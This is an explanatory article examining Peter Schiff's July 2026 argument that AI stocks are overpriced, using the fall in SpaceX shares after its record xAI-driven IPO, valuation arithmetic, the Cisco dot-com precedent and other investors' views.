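# Peter Schiff's July 2026 warning about AI stocks and the 46% fall in SpaceX shares

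## SpaceX's stock market listing and its fall from $225 to $120

Peter Schiff is an American investor and the chief economist of the investment firm Europac. On 20 July 2026 he wrote on the social network X that AI is not a bubble but AI stocks are, and pointed to the shares of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX had first sold shares to the public just over five weeks earlier. The shares had since fallen as low as $120, which was 46% below their high according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Isn't a Bubble, AI Stocks Are'* (2026).

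A bubble is a price far above what a company's foreseeable profits can justify, held up by the expectation that others will pay more. By that definition, shares in the companies selling a technology can be a bubble even if the technology is as useful as its admirers think. A price can also fall by half without there having been a bubble. The 46% fall in SpaceX shares therefore doesn't settle whether Schiff was right, although the dispute began with it.

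### Why a rocket company counted as an AI stock

Until early 2026 SpaceX mainly launched rockets and sold internet access through its Starlink satellites. On 2 February it took over xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 to build AI models and which makes the chatbot Grok. The takeover also brought in the social network X (formerly Twitter), which xAI had bought in March 2025. Both acquisition dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus that American law requires before a share sale.

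The merged company reports its results in three segments. The 2025 figures below come from SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the next version of the prospectus, and include xAI for the whole year, as though the merger had already happened. Capital spending is money spent on lasting assets, here mostly data centres, chips, rockets and satellites.

| Segment | What it sells | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
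|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Rocket launches | $4.1bn | −$0.7bn | $3.8bn |
| Connectivity | Starlink internet | $11.4bn | +$4.4bn | $4.2bn |
| AI | Grok, X, computing power | $3.2bn | −$6.4bn | $12.7bn |

SpaceX made more of its revenue from satellite internet than from rockets, but most of its capital spending went to AI. The AI segment brought in 17% of revenue and accounted for 61% of capital spending, a share that rose to 76% in the first three months of 2026.

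New contracts pushed SpaceX further towards AI. On an investors' podcast, 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Goes Public!*, the host Eric Bleeker argued that SpaceX "has become an AI story", based mainly on its deals to rent out computing power. Few people used Grok, so xAI had computing power to spare while its rivals were short of it. In May Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in SpaceX's data centres. In June Google agreed to pay $920 million a month. The two deals total about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. But either customer can cancel at 90 days' notice, and Bleeker was wary of assuming that SpaceX could get such terms again.

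The most ambitious part of the plan is to put data centres in orbit. The satellites would carry AI chips, run on sunlight and radiate their heat into space, and Starlink would relay the results to the ground. SpaceX argues that electricity supply on Earth will hold AI back, and that a solar panel in the right orbit yields more than five times as much energy as the same panel on the ground because there is no night and no atmosphere in the way. It expects to start deploying the satellites in 2028 at the earliest.

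All of this depends on Starship, the giant reusable rocket that SpaceX was still testing. Bleeker estimated that putting five gigawatts of computing into orbit each year would take a thousand Starship launches annually, and that Starship might fly at scale by around 2030. Bleeker also doubted the promised savings. Supporters of orbital data centres put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre on land at $60 billion, including $25 billion for cooling, power equipment and other items mostly unnecessary in orbit. The research group Epoch AI estimates that those items cost only $12–13 billion. Nobody has a practical way to repair a broken server in orbit.

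An investor who bought SpaceX shares in June was buying into a profitable internet business, a rocket business and a very large bet on AI.

### The terms of the offering

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Companies usually announce a price range, gauge demand, and then set the final price. Musk instead named a fixed price of $135 a share in advance. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed the price on 11 June, and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange the next day.

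SpaceX offered 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion, the largest IPO on record at the time. The previous record-holder, the oil company Saudi Aramco, raised $29.4 billion in 2019, according to WNYC's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*.

Later accounts give about $86 billion because the banks running the sale had an option to buy another 83,333,333 shares at the same price, and by 15 June they had used all of it. That added $11.25 billion, for a total of $86.2 billion. After paying the banks about $500 million in fees, SpaceX kept $85.7 billion, as The Straits Times' *SpaceX surges 20% in first full day of trading* (2026) explained. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) calls the $85.7 billion "gross proceeds", but the prospectus gives it as the net figure, and multiplying the shares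 by the price shows that the prospectus is right.

All this money went to SpaceX, which put AI computing infrastructure first among its intended uses. The company kept the money when the shares later fell, and the people holding the shares bore the loss.

### A trillion-dollar company with few shares to trade

SpaceX's market value, which is its share price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding, was almost $1.77 trillion at the IPO price, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Seeks $75 Billion in Record IPO to Fund AI, Launch* (2026). Investors paid $86 billion for roughly 5% of the company, and the market value applies their price per share to the other 95% as well.

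Most of that 95% could not be sold right away because Musk, SpaceX's employees and its early backers had accepted lock-ups, agreements not to sell for a set time after an IPO. Musk and other insiders agreed to wait 366 days. Other early investors had a 180-day lock-up that lifted in stages, with the first release due after the company's first quarterly results. SpaceX's free float, the shares available to trade, was tiny for a company of its size. Brown (2026) noted in *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO, spiked above $225* that the release due on 6 August could more than quadruple the float.

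When many buyers compete for a small float, fairly little money can move the price a long way. On 15 June the shares rose 20%, which added $412 billion to SpaceX's market value. All the shares sold in the IPO were worth about $123 billion at that day's close. Small investors did much of the buying. The Straits Times cited Vanda Research data showing that they bought as much SpaceX stock in its first two days as they had bought in the entire US stock market the week before. In the same report, Max Gokhman, a fund manager at Franklin Templeton, was already wondering what would happen once that demand faded and employees could sell their shares.

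### The price in June and July

On the first day the shares opened at $150 and reached $176.52 within the hour, according to Space Foundation's *SpaceX IPO Closes Higher Than $160 Per Share* (2026). They later peaked at $225.64. The financial site Parameter dates the peak to Tuesday 16 June, the third trading day, and reports that the price had slipped back by the close. The next morning the shares dropped another 6%. Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Clears $200, Then Drops*, found no bad news behind the drop and put it down to people cashing in their gains.

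A week after the peak, the shares briefly traded below their first trading price of 12 June (Combs, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market*). They steadied for a while, and Google Finance's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp* page shows them at just over $152 on 9 July. In the slide that then caught Schiff's attention, The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) recorded the first trades under the $135 IPO price on 15 July, which left even IPO buyers with losses on paper. A Chinese market report, 金融界's *美股异动丨SpaceX上市后辉煌尽失，股价腰斩再创新低至110美元* (2026), recorded the low of 27 July.

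| Date (2026) | Price | Kind of price | Against the $135 IPO price | Against the $225.64 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | $135 | IPO price | – | – |
| 12 June | $150 | First trade | +11% | – |
| 12 June | $160.95 | Close | +19% | – |
| 15 June | $192.46 | Close | +43% | – |
| 16 June | $225.64 | Peak, during trading | +67% | – |
| 16 June | $201.80 | Close | +49% | −11% |
| 23 June | $147.11 | Low at the opening | +9% | −35% |
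| 9 July | $152.16 | Close | +13% | −33% |
| 15 July | $134 | First day below the IPO price | −1% | −41% |
| 20 July | Just under $120 | Close | −11% | −47% |
| 27 July | $110 | Low during trading | −19% | −51% |

The highest closing price was $211.39, which is consistent with the data site Equibles, which gives $211 as the top of the range of closing prices. The date of that close is hard to establish. Moadel reports that the shares closed at $201.80 on the day of the peak, so either the record close came later that week or one of the two figures is wrong. The arithmetic below doesn't depend on the date.

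### What the 46% measures

A fall from the $225 peak to $121 is a drop of $104, or 46% of the peak price. At $120, the drop is closer to 47%.

The starting point matters far more. At $121, the shares were only about 10% below the IPO price. The fall from the highest close to the close on 20 July was about 43%. This is arguably the fairest measure because it compares two closing prices, while the 46% figure starts from a price that lasted only moments.

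Shareholders' losses depended on when they bought. At $121, a $10,000 investment in the IPO was worth about $8,960 and needed a 12% rise to break even, while the same amount invested at the peak was worth about $5,380 and needed an 86% rise. People who had held shares since before the listing could still be well ahead. Some employees had options to buy at an average of $27.65, and in the spring SpaceX had bought back a small number of ordinary shares at an average of about $105. Lock-ups kept most of these people from selling, so their gains were mostly on paper.

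The 46% figure is correct, but it measures the loss on shares bought at their peak, the worst possible time. The 10% fall from the IPO price is better evidence about the price SpaceX set, and a fall of that size within six weeks of an IPO is unremarkable. The larger fall reflects how far buyers in the open market had bid the shares above the IPO price and how quickly they changed their minds.

### How much SpaceX was worth at the peak

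Reports differ on SpaceX's peak market value. The Straits Times reported a value of more than $2.6 trillion in June, while Parameter reported a peak of more than $3 trillion.

SpaceX's market value is hard to calculate largely because its two classes of shares complicate the count. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which carry ten. After the IPO there were 7.46 billion Class A shares and 5.70 billion Class B shares, or 13.16 billion in all. At $225.64 a share, the company was worth $2.97 trillion.

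But Musk does not fully own 1.30 billion of those Class B shares yet. He can vote them, but keeps them only if SpaceX hits a series of market-value targets and meets a further condition. For a billion of the shares, that condition is a permanent colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants. For the rest, it is data centres beyond Earth on an enormous scale. Excluding all 1.30 billion shares gives a market value of $2.68 trillion.

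That looks like a neat explanation for the lower figure in the press, but it is probably not the right one. The same Straits Times article values SpaceX at $1.75 trillion with the shares at $134, which implies about 13.1 billion shares, so it must be counting Musk's. Its June figure is more likely a closing value: at $201.80, the full share count gives about $2.66 trillion. The higher figure seems to come from a slightly larger count. Google Finance showed a market value of $2.02 trillion at $152.16, which implies nearly 13.3 billion shares, and on that count the peak works out at almost exactly $3 trillion. (The same page lists 7.57 billion shares outstanding, apparently Class A alone. Anyone who multiplied that by the price would have concluded that SpaceX was worth $1.15 trillion.)

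SpaceX was briefly worth just under $3 trillion on 16 June and about $2.7 trillion by that evening. At the close on 20 July, it was worth a little under $1.6 trillion, based on the full share count.

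## Schiff's case that AI is useful and its shares overpriced

Schiff had been calling American shares overpriced long before SpaceX went public. He started as a stockbroker in the early 1990s, co-founded the brokerage Euro Pacific Capital, and made his name by warning of the 2008 financial crisis. His warning about AI stocks is part of his long-running argument that the United States relies on borrowed money, that the dollar will lose much of its value and that people should own gold.

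### Schiff's job and what he sells

News reports in July 2026 described Schiff's job differently. IBTimes UK called him chief economist of Europac, while Benzinga's *Peter Schiff Says SPCX's Decline Could Spell the End of AI Boom* called him a co-founder of Echelon Wealth Partners (SPCX is SpaceX's ticker symbol). The IBTimes UK description appears to be the current one, since SALT's *Peter Schiff*, a conference biography, lists him as chief economist and global strategist of Euro Pacific Capital, now a division of the broker Alliance Global Partners. According to CMT Association's *Peter D. Schiff*, he founded a Canadian firm that was later renamed Echelon.

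Schiff also has gold to sell. He founded SchiffGold, a precious metals dealer, and an asset management firm in Puerto Rico. Goldmoney's *Peter Schiff* adds that he is an investor in Goldmoney, a gold storage business, and advises it. People who fear for their shares and their dollars are a gold dealer's natural customers. A mining company with a copper and gold project sponsored the June podcast episode in which Schiff discussed SpaceX's listing. (The sponsorship doesn't all pull one way. NetSuite, which belongs to Oracle, paid for part of a July episode that dwelt on the fall in Oracle's shares.)

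These interests don't make the argument wrong, and Schiff presumably sells gold because he believes in it. But gloom about shares suits his business better than optimism would, so an investor can learn very little from his gloom alone and more from his reasons.

### From a question to a verdict

In *A Complete Meltdown Is Coming*, an episode of The Peter Schiff Show released just after SpaceX shares began trading, Schiff called the moment the "peak of the bubble" and complained that a loss-making company was trading at 100 times its revenue. That figure was about right. SpaceX's 2025 revenue, including xAI's, was $18.7 billion, so its market value was 95 times revenue at the IPO price and 113 times at the first day's close. The shares rose another 40% from that close before they peaked.

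By 13 July they had fallen below $137, and Schiff asked on X whether "the bloom is coming off the AI rose". He added that if the AI boom slowed, "higher inflation, rising interest rates, and war" would drag down an overpriced stock market. In his view, enthusiasm for AI was supporting much more than just AI companies.

Benzinga's *Peter Schiff Says AI Stock Bubble Has Popped Amid SPCX's Decline* quotes a post Schiff wrote a week later, on 20 July. In it, he said "more air" was coming out of "the AI bubble" as Kimi K3, a cheap new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, increased competition, and that the bubble had "likely already popped". After the market closed that evening, he added that the chart did not look good. The phrase "the AI bubble" conflicts slightly with his statement that AI is not a bubble, though his meaning is clear enough.

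The notes for a late-July episode of The Peter Schiff Show describe an AI trade that had "cracked" and cite companies other than SpaceX. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was down 10% after raising its spending plans, and Oracle was down 41% on the year. According to Benzinga's *Peter Schiff Says the AI Bubble Has 'a Lot More Air'* (2026), Schiff wrote on 28 July that the SpaceX IPO seemed to have "marked the peak of the AI bubble" and that overhyped shares still had a "lot more air" to lose. He put SpaceX 52% below its high, which implies a price of about $108.

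Schiff grew more confident as the price fell. Apart from the remark about Kimi K3, the quoted posts contain no news about any AI company's future earnings, so his argument rests mostly on the price fall, which can't show whether AI shares are overpriced.

### How a useful technology can be a bad investment

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the posts goes roughly like this:

1. AI works, and people will use more and more of it.
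2. Most of the gains may go to the people who use AI and to rival suppliers.
3. Share prices assume that today's AI companies will keep a large part of the gains.
4. Share prices can therefore collapse while the use of AI keeps growing.

Schiff has said repeatedly that the technology is real and the shares are overvalued. He says much less about who will get the gains, though his comment on Kimi K3 comes closest among the July posts. His argument needs to address this, because a technology that spreads everywhere should otherwise make its sellers rich.

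Suppose, for example, that an AI service saves a customer $100 and costs $20 to run. A company with no competitors could charge almost $100 and keep nearly $80. If a rival then offers an equally good service for $25, the first company has to match that price and keeps only $5. The service is as useful as before and the customer is $75 better off, but the seller's profit has fallen by 94%. Anyone who bought the shares expecting a profit of $80 has lost most of their money. This could happen in AI, but showing that it's possible doesn't establish that competition will be that fierce.

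Schiff also believes AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, IBTimes UK reported. This fits his view that AI is useful, since only a very capable technology could do that, but it is harder to reconcile with his low opinion of AI shares. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, employers save a lot in wages, and AI companies can charge for some of that saving. For Schiff to be right about both jobs and shares, either competition must leave most of the saving with employers or their customers, or the job losses must damage the wider economy enough to hurt AI companies too. Either could happen, and Schiff doesn't say in his posts which he expects.

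### A trillion dollars of hardware that ages quickly

In May, before SpaceX listed, Schiff made a separate argument about the equipment AI companies were buying. The Peter Schiff Show's *The Debt, the AI Bubble, and Strategy's Liquidity Crisis… It's All Connected* put capital spending on AI at a trillion dollars a year, funded by layoffs and forgone investment in manufacturing. Ehsan's *The $1 Trillion AI CapEx Bubble Is Hiding a Massive Capital Misallocation* quotes him as saying the equipment would be obsolete in "5 or 6 years, maybe, maybe quicker".

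The short life matters because of depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading an asset's cost over the years it will be in use. Spending $1 trillion on roads that last fifty years costs $20 billion a year, while spending it on chips that last five years costs $200 billion a year. If companies buy another $1 trillion of chips every year, the annual cost reaches $1 trillion in the fifth year. To break even, AI companies and their customers would have to earn enough from the equipment to cover that cost plus electricity and salaries.

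The trillion-dollar figure was probably too high. According to Ehsan, Microsoft spent $30.9 billion in the March quarter, Alphabet $35.7 billion and Amazon $44.2 billion, while Meta planned to spend $125–145 billion for the year. Annualised, that comes to about $580 billion for the four, so other companies would have to spend more than $400 billion to bring the total to a trillion. By late July the figure on Schiff's own podcast was "roughly three-quarters of a trillion". The argument still holds with the smaller number, but the amount needed to break even falls by a quarter.

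Whether the companies can clear it depends mostly on growth. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put its AI revenue at $37 billion a year, up 123% from a year earlier, while its capital spending was running at about $124 billion a year. Two more years of growth at that pace would raise the revenue to $184 billion, but growth at half that pace would raise it to only $96 billion. The hardware could look like a bargain or a waste depending on the assumed growth rate, which Schiff doesn't specify in his warning about obsolete chips.

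Schiff's claim that money is being misallocated is also different from his claim that shares are overpriced. He asked what companies would otherwise have done with the money, which is a question about the whole economy. Money that a data centre owner wastes on chips is still revenue for the chipmaker, whose shares may do very well while the waste continues. The waste hurts those shares once buyers decide they have bought too much, because they stop ordering and the suppliers' profits disappear. In his late-July podcast, Schiff compared this with the dot-com years, when the early favourites of the internet boom went bankrupt and pulled down the companies that had equipped them.

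Inflation and war matter to the argument because they can raise interest rates, which hurts technology companies in two ways. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and The Peter Schiff Show's *The AI Cash Cows Just Became Cash Vacuums* argued in July that AI was turning the technology industry's best cash generators into massive borrowers. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, had shrunk to $1.2 billion over the previous year. Higher rates also make distant profits worth less today. A profit of $100 expected in ten years is worth about $61 today to an investor who wants 5% a year, and about $51 to one who wants 7%. Companies whose profits lie mostly in the future, as SpaceX's do, therefore lose more when rates rise. Oil prices rose 30% in July as fighting with Iran resumed, according to the podcast's notes, and more expensive oil feeds inflation,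 which tends to push interest rates up.

The mechanism is standard finance, but Schiff's version is hard to pin down because he kept changing the trigger. In May he said rising interest rates would burst the bubble. On 20 July he said a Chinese model was deflating it, and a few days later he named Japan's debt as the trigger.

### Cisco from 2000 to 2025

Cisco is the best-known case of a sound business whose shares were a terrible purchase. It makes the switches and routers that carry internet traffic, and in March 2000 it briefly became the most valuable company in the world. Its sales had grown by nearly 60% a year since 1995, according to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high*, and its shares had risen by about 4,000%. Investors correctly believed that the internet would remake the economy and that Cisco would supply the equipment.

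Cisco's shares peaked at a closing price of $80.06, then lost nearly 90% of their value. The company's market value fell from more than $550 billion to a low of around $60 billion in October 2002 (Estrada, 2026, *Critical infrastructure for the AI era*). The shares did not close above their old peak until December 2025, more than 25 and a half years later, when they reached $80.25 (Vlastelica and Reinicke, 2025, *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*).

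Cisco's business recovered much faster than its shares. Cisco (2001) reported a loss of $1.0 billion for the financial year to July 2001, caused largely by $2.1 billion of unsold inventory and $1.2 billion of restructuring costs. The company returned to profit the next year and earned $4.4 billion in its 2004 financial year, compared with $2.7 billion in the boom year of 2000. In the table, the peak column uses results for the year to July 2000, and the recovery column uses results for the year to July 2025, as published by Cisco (2025).

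| | At the peak, March 2000 | At the recovery, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing share price | $80.06 | $80.25 |
| Annual sales | $18.9bn | $56.7bn |
| Earnings per share | $0.36 | $2.61 |
| Price divided by earnings per share | 222 | 31 |
| Market value | Over $550bn | About $300bn |

Earnings per share rose sevenfold, but the price investors would pay for each dollar of earnings fell by almost the same factor, so the share price barely changed. Excluding acquisition costs and other special items, Cisco earned $0.53 a share in 2000, which lowers the first price-earnings multiple to 151 but doesn't change the conclusion. Cisco's market value was still far below its old peak because the company had bought back many of its shares. The comparison ignores inflation, which makes the investors' result worse, and dividends, which make it better.

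Cisco's shares fell without a collapse in internet use. Their price, at 222 times earnings, depended on uninterrupted growth. Analysts had expected sales to grow by more than 35% a year for two more years, to more than $34 billion in the 2002 financial year. Sales that year were $18.9 billion, the same as in 2000.

Rapid growth in AI revenue after June 2026 would not by itself show that AI shares had been fairly priced. Cisco's shares peaked in March 2000, but its chief executive, John Chambers, said that sales were still growing at more than 60% a year through that December. In the quarter to July 2001, sales were 25% lower than a year earlier.

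Spending on AI data centres helped lift Cisco's shares back to their dot-com peak, and by May 2026 they had reached $119.36. If Schiff is right about AI stocks, Cisco's recovery was partly due to another bubble.

### Which shares were overpriced

The Cisco case shows that share prices can collapse while a technology spreads. Whether prices in July 2026 were too high depends on what each company will earn, and Schiff gives no estimate of that in his posts. "AI stocks" also covers companies in very different positions. At its peak, Cisco was profitable and valued at about 29 times its annual sales. SpaceX was making a loss when it listed at 95 times its sales, so the comparison supports Schiff's case there. Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, looks less extreme, at about 16 times its latest quarterly revenue, annualised. That multiple is based on Ehsan's figures of $5.16 trillion for its market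 value in the spring and $81.6 billion for the quarter's revenue.

Even 16 times sales could be far too much to pay for Nvidia if its customers stop buying, as Cisco's did, but anyone who calls the shares overpriced for that reason has to argue that they will. The same share price can be reasonable on one forecast and absurd on another, and calling it a "bubble" only shows which forecast the speaker has in mind.

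Schiff has sometimes gone much further than calling the shares overvalued. In *Fake Jobs, Fake Assets, Fake Victory*, a May episode of The Peter Schiff Show, he predicted that most AI stocks "will go to zero". Cisco's history doesn't support that claim, since the company survived and prospered. Shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon could go to zero only if their large non-AI businesses failed too. The milder claim, that investors paid too much for future profits, is much easier to defend.

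### Schiff's record

Schiff's best-known success came in August 2006, when he predicted a recession live on CNBC, according to Real Vision's *Peter Schiff*. The recession began sixteen months later, in December 2007, and turned into the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. His prediction was early but close enough to be useful, and he named the housing market as the danger when few prominent commentators did. He was also among the first well-known critics of Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that later collapsed, according to quoththeraven's *Peter Schiff's Blistering Case Against Michael Saylor*.

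Other warnings by Schiff have held up poorly. In January 2017, *This Economist Says the U.S. Can't Contain Its 'Debt Bomb'* (Hincks, 2017) reported his view that the country could not contain its debts for much longer. More than nine years later, the debt had reached $40 trillion and interest rates on it were painfully high, but the crisis he predicted had not come. In January 2025, his podcast, The Peter Schiff Show, discussed a bubble in American shares in the episode *The Consensus Trades Are About to Unravel*. But the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, set another all-time high on 14 May 2026, according to AP's *Cisco leads Wall Street to more records*. Schiff had also raised concerns about AI in the podcast episode *The Fed's Forever Blowing Bubbles* (The Peter Schiff Show, 2025) in November 2025, about seven months before SpaceX's shares peaked.

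Listeners who sold their shares on these warnings missed large gains, but those who bought gold instead may not regret it. Gold rose 64% in 2025, according to the podcast's year-end episode, so Schiff was right that year about the asset he recommends most often.

Schiff's record is hard to use as evidence because he warns so often. The podcast episode list shown alongside The Peter Schiff Show's *We Made a Deal With the Devil… Now the Devil Is Collecting* includes "The Real Crash Is Finally Here", from around January 2026, with another crisis in almost every month. Someone who always forecasts a crash will have forecast every crash that happens, without giving a useful signal about when to sell. Ehsan's description of him as "famously skeptical, often early" seems fair.

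The July posts are more useful than most of Schiff's warnings because they date the bubble's peak. If the bubble peaked with the SpaceX IPO, AI shares as a group should not have climbed well above their June 2026 prices in the following months. By November, Schiff had broadened his warning on the podcast, calling AI stocks "only the subprime" of a bubble in everything.

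## Investors who blamed SpaceX's own price, and investors who defended AI valuations

Schiff treated SpaceX as evidence about AI stocks in general. Some other investors thought SpaceX's price was absurd regardless of what happened to the rest of the industry. Others thought AI companies, including SpaceX, were growing fast enough to justify high prices.

### Growing sales and growing losses

In July the critics kept citing SpaceX's net losses of about $4.9 billion in 2025 and about $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026. The company lost almost as much in that quarter as in all of 2025. The figures match those in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June draft of its prospectus, which reports losses of $4,937 million and $4,276 million.

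| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.4bn | $14.0bn | $18.7bn | $4.1bn | $4.7bn |
| Operating result | −$3.5bn | +$0.5bn | −$2.6bn | +$0.03bn | −$1.9bn |
| Net result | −$4.6bn | +$0.8bn | −$4.9bn | −$0.5bn | −$4.3bn |
| Capital spending | $4.4bn | $11.2bn | $20.7bn | $4.1bn | $10.1bn |

Revenue growth was also slowing, from 33% in 2025 to 15% in the first quarter of 2026. Starlink's subscribers more than doubled in a year, from 5.0 million to 10.3 million, but average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $86 to $66. The AI segment's revenue was $818 million that quarter, barely above its quarterly average for 2025, because the big contracts with Anthropic and Google came later.

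The losses also understate how much cash SpaceX was spending. Its operations brought in $1.0 billion in the quarter, and it spent ten times that on long-term assets. SpaceX will deduct most of that spending from profits in later years as depreciation, so the first-quarter loss includes very little of it.

A defender can point out that SpaceX was building data centres and rockets that hadn't started to make money. For that reason, nobody could settle the argument from the accounts alone.

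### Five critics who disagreed about AI

Five well-known investors called SpaceX overpriced in June or July. They had very different opinions of other AI shares.

| Investor | Objection to SpaceX | View of other AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Black | Price too high for the expected growth | Nvidia is far cheaper for what it earns |
| Steve Eisman | "Ridiculous" at over 100 times revenue | Avoid the companies selling AI and buy their suppliers |
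| Whitney Tilson | The most overvalued large company ever | A bubble in pure AI companies, but established platforms are worth buying |
| Michael Burry | Several small businesses, together worth less than $1 trillion | Sceptical of Nvidia too |
| Jeremy Grantham | The "craziest IPO in the history of man" | A bubble, like the US market as a whole |

Black, a fund manager at The Future Fund, had the narrowest complaint, which was about SpaceX's valuation. When SpaceX traded above $200, he put it at about 150 times its expected 2026 EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), compared with about 19 times for Nvidia, according to Stocktwits' *Gary Black Questions SpaceX Valuation After $650B Selloff Since Peak*. If anything, the comparison understates how expensive SpaceX was, because EBITDA leaves out depreciation, a heavy cost for any company that owns AI chips.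 SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA for 2025 was $6.6 billion, but it made an operating loss that year. Black had also said SpaceX wouldn't excite him until it fell below $100, which would still make it a $1.3 trillion company.

Eisman made his name by betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis. He joked in an interview with Tully (2026), *Big Short legend Steve Eisman says everyone is buying the wrong AI*, that SpaceX had the revenue of Kellogg's, the maker of Froot Loops. SpaceX's revenue actually matches that of Ferrero, the Italian group that bought Kellogg's cereal business. He called Grok a "third-tier product" and thought it strange to build a conglomerate of rockets, satellites and AI when most investors prefer companies that do one thing.

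More broadly, Eisman expects the companies selling AI to cut prices while their costs climb, because users switch easily between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Alphabet spent $80 billion on AI in 2025 out of its own cash flow, but for 2026 it planned to spend $180–190 billion and raised $85 billion by selling shares. Benzinga's *'Big Short' Star Steve Eisman Turns Bearish On Hyperscalers (But Not Nvidia)* (2026) reports that he compared the big cloud companies to airlines, which need enormous capital and have little power over prices. He preferred to own the cloud companies' suppliers, such as Nvidia, Arista and Cisco.

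The suppliers' revenue comes from the cloud companies' spending, so Eisman's position makes sense only while the cloud companies can keep raising money. They may be able to do so for years.

Hedge Fund Alpha's *2026 VIS* (2026) describes a talk in which Tilson, a former hedge fund manager who now writes investment newsletters, called the bubble obvious in companies that do nothing but AI. He predicted that OpenAI would never go public and might be worth close to nothing. But he recommended the established technology platforms that use AI to increase their revenue. That group probably includes some of the companies Eisman wanted to avoid, so the two critics agreed about SpaceX but could have disagreed about Alphabet.

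Burry, another investor who foresaw the 2008 crisis, described SpaceX as "fundamentally a small space company" with a niche telecoms business, a troubled social network and a lesser version of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. *Michael Burry is 'tempted' to short Elon Musk's SpaceX* (Pringle, 2026) reported that he was tempted by put options, contracts that gain value when a share falls, but didn't buy any. A put expiring in December 2026 cost about $6.75 when the shares were around $212. 金融界 later cited his view that SpaceX wasn't worth even $1 trillion, or about $76 a share. He also had doubts about Nvidia, whose finance chief in November 2025 rebutted his claim about how long its chips last (Fortune, 2025).

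Grantham, the co-founder of the investment firm GMO, comes closest to Schiff's view. In an April interview reported by Fortune (2026), he saw a "slim to none" chance of the AI bubble not bursting. By July, according to Cabili (2026) in *Jeremy Grantham warns the AI boom has pushed stocks to a historic*, he was citing an American stock market worth 235% of the country's annual output and calling SpaceX's IPO a possible sign of the top. In MoneyWeek's *Jeremy Grantham*, he complained that about 90% of the revenue projected in SpaceX's prospectus came from AI, where Anthropic and others were beating it. He seems to have meant SpaceX's estimate of the size of its markets, a much looser figure than a revenue forecast.

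*Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) defines a "bubble" as an inflation-adjusted price two standard deviations above an asset class's long-term trend. If prices varied around their trend in a bell curve, they would be that high only about 2% of the time. This test needs a long price history, so it can't be applied to a company five weeks after its IPO. Grantham therefore bases his case against SpaceX on his reading of the prospectus. He has accepted the label "permabear", so his pessimism, like Schiff's, is weak evidence about when prices will fall.

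### Whether SpaceX's price can be separated from AI

Black's position is less separate from Schiff's than it sounds. An investor can think Nvidia is fairly priced and SpaceX absurdly overpriced, but much of SpaceX's price was itself a bet on AI. Keith Snyder, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, attributed 71% of the company's value to xAI in a June Fortune article (2026). Snyder said he could approach a $2 trillion valuation only by assuming "almost comical growth for AI", and even then he fell short.

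If Snyder is roughly right, the claim that SpaceX alone was mispriced is mostly about xAI's place in the industry. AI might earn enormous profits, with little of the money going to xAI. This view would explain a steep fall in SpaceX without a similar fall in stronger AI companies, whereas Schiff's view implies that they would fall together.

Other broadly sceptical valuations of the shares differed by a factor of about two. Just before the listing, the research firm Morningstar estimated a fair value of $63 a share, or about $780 billion in all, as R&D World reported. The hedge fund manager Doug Kass arrived at about $70. The Daily Upside's *Bulls Dominate Wall Street's Analysis of SpaceX* gives the research firm MoffettNathanson's target as $131, close to the IPO price.

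Tilson's valuation was much lower. Benzinga quotes him as calling SpaceX "nearly 10 times overvalued" in July, which implies a fair value of less than $200 billion. That would be about 40 times Starlink's 2025 operating profit and would leave almost nothing for the rockets, the computing contracts or the chance that any of Musk's larger plans work. A value that low is hard to defend unless Starlink's growth is nearly over.

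### Why Black said 40 times revenue and Tilson said 92

A sales multiple is a company's value divided by a year's revenue. Black put SpaceX's multiple at about 40 when the company was worth around $1.7 trillion, while Tilson put it at 92 at a similar value. The figures differ because Black and Tilson used revenue from different years.

Tilson used trailing revenue, the sales SpaceX had already made, which came to $19.3 billion over the four quarters to March 2026. Black used forward revenue, the sales analysts expect. In a 19 July post collected by Gary Black Tracker (2026), he wrote "over 40x forward EV/Rev". A value of $1.7 trillion at 40 times revenue implies sales of about $42 billion. Morgan Stanley was forecasting $45 billion for 2026.

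Using the full count of 13.16 billion shares, the multiples look like this:

| Share price | Market value | 2025 revenue ($18.7bn) | Four quarters to March 2026 ($19.3bn) | Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2026 ($45bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $225.64 (peak) | $2.97tn | 159 | 154 | 66 |
| $135 (IPO price) | $1.78tn | 95 | 92 | 39 |
| $120 (20 July) | $1.58tn | 85 | 82 | 35 |

The IPO price gives almost exactly the numbers both critics cited. Tilson probably did his calculation when the shares were still near $135, because the trailing multiple had fallen to 82 by the evening of 20 July.

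"EV" in Black's post stands for enterprise value, which is a company's market value plus its debt, minus its cash. Those adjustments can't explain much of the difference. SpaceX's total liabilities in March were $60.5 billion, under 4% of $1.7 trillion, and the IPO raised more cash than the company owed then.

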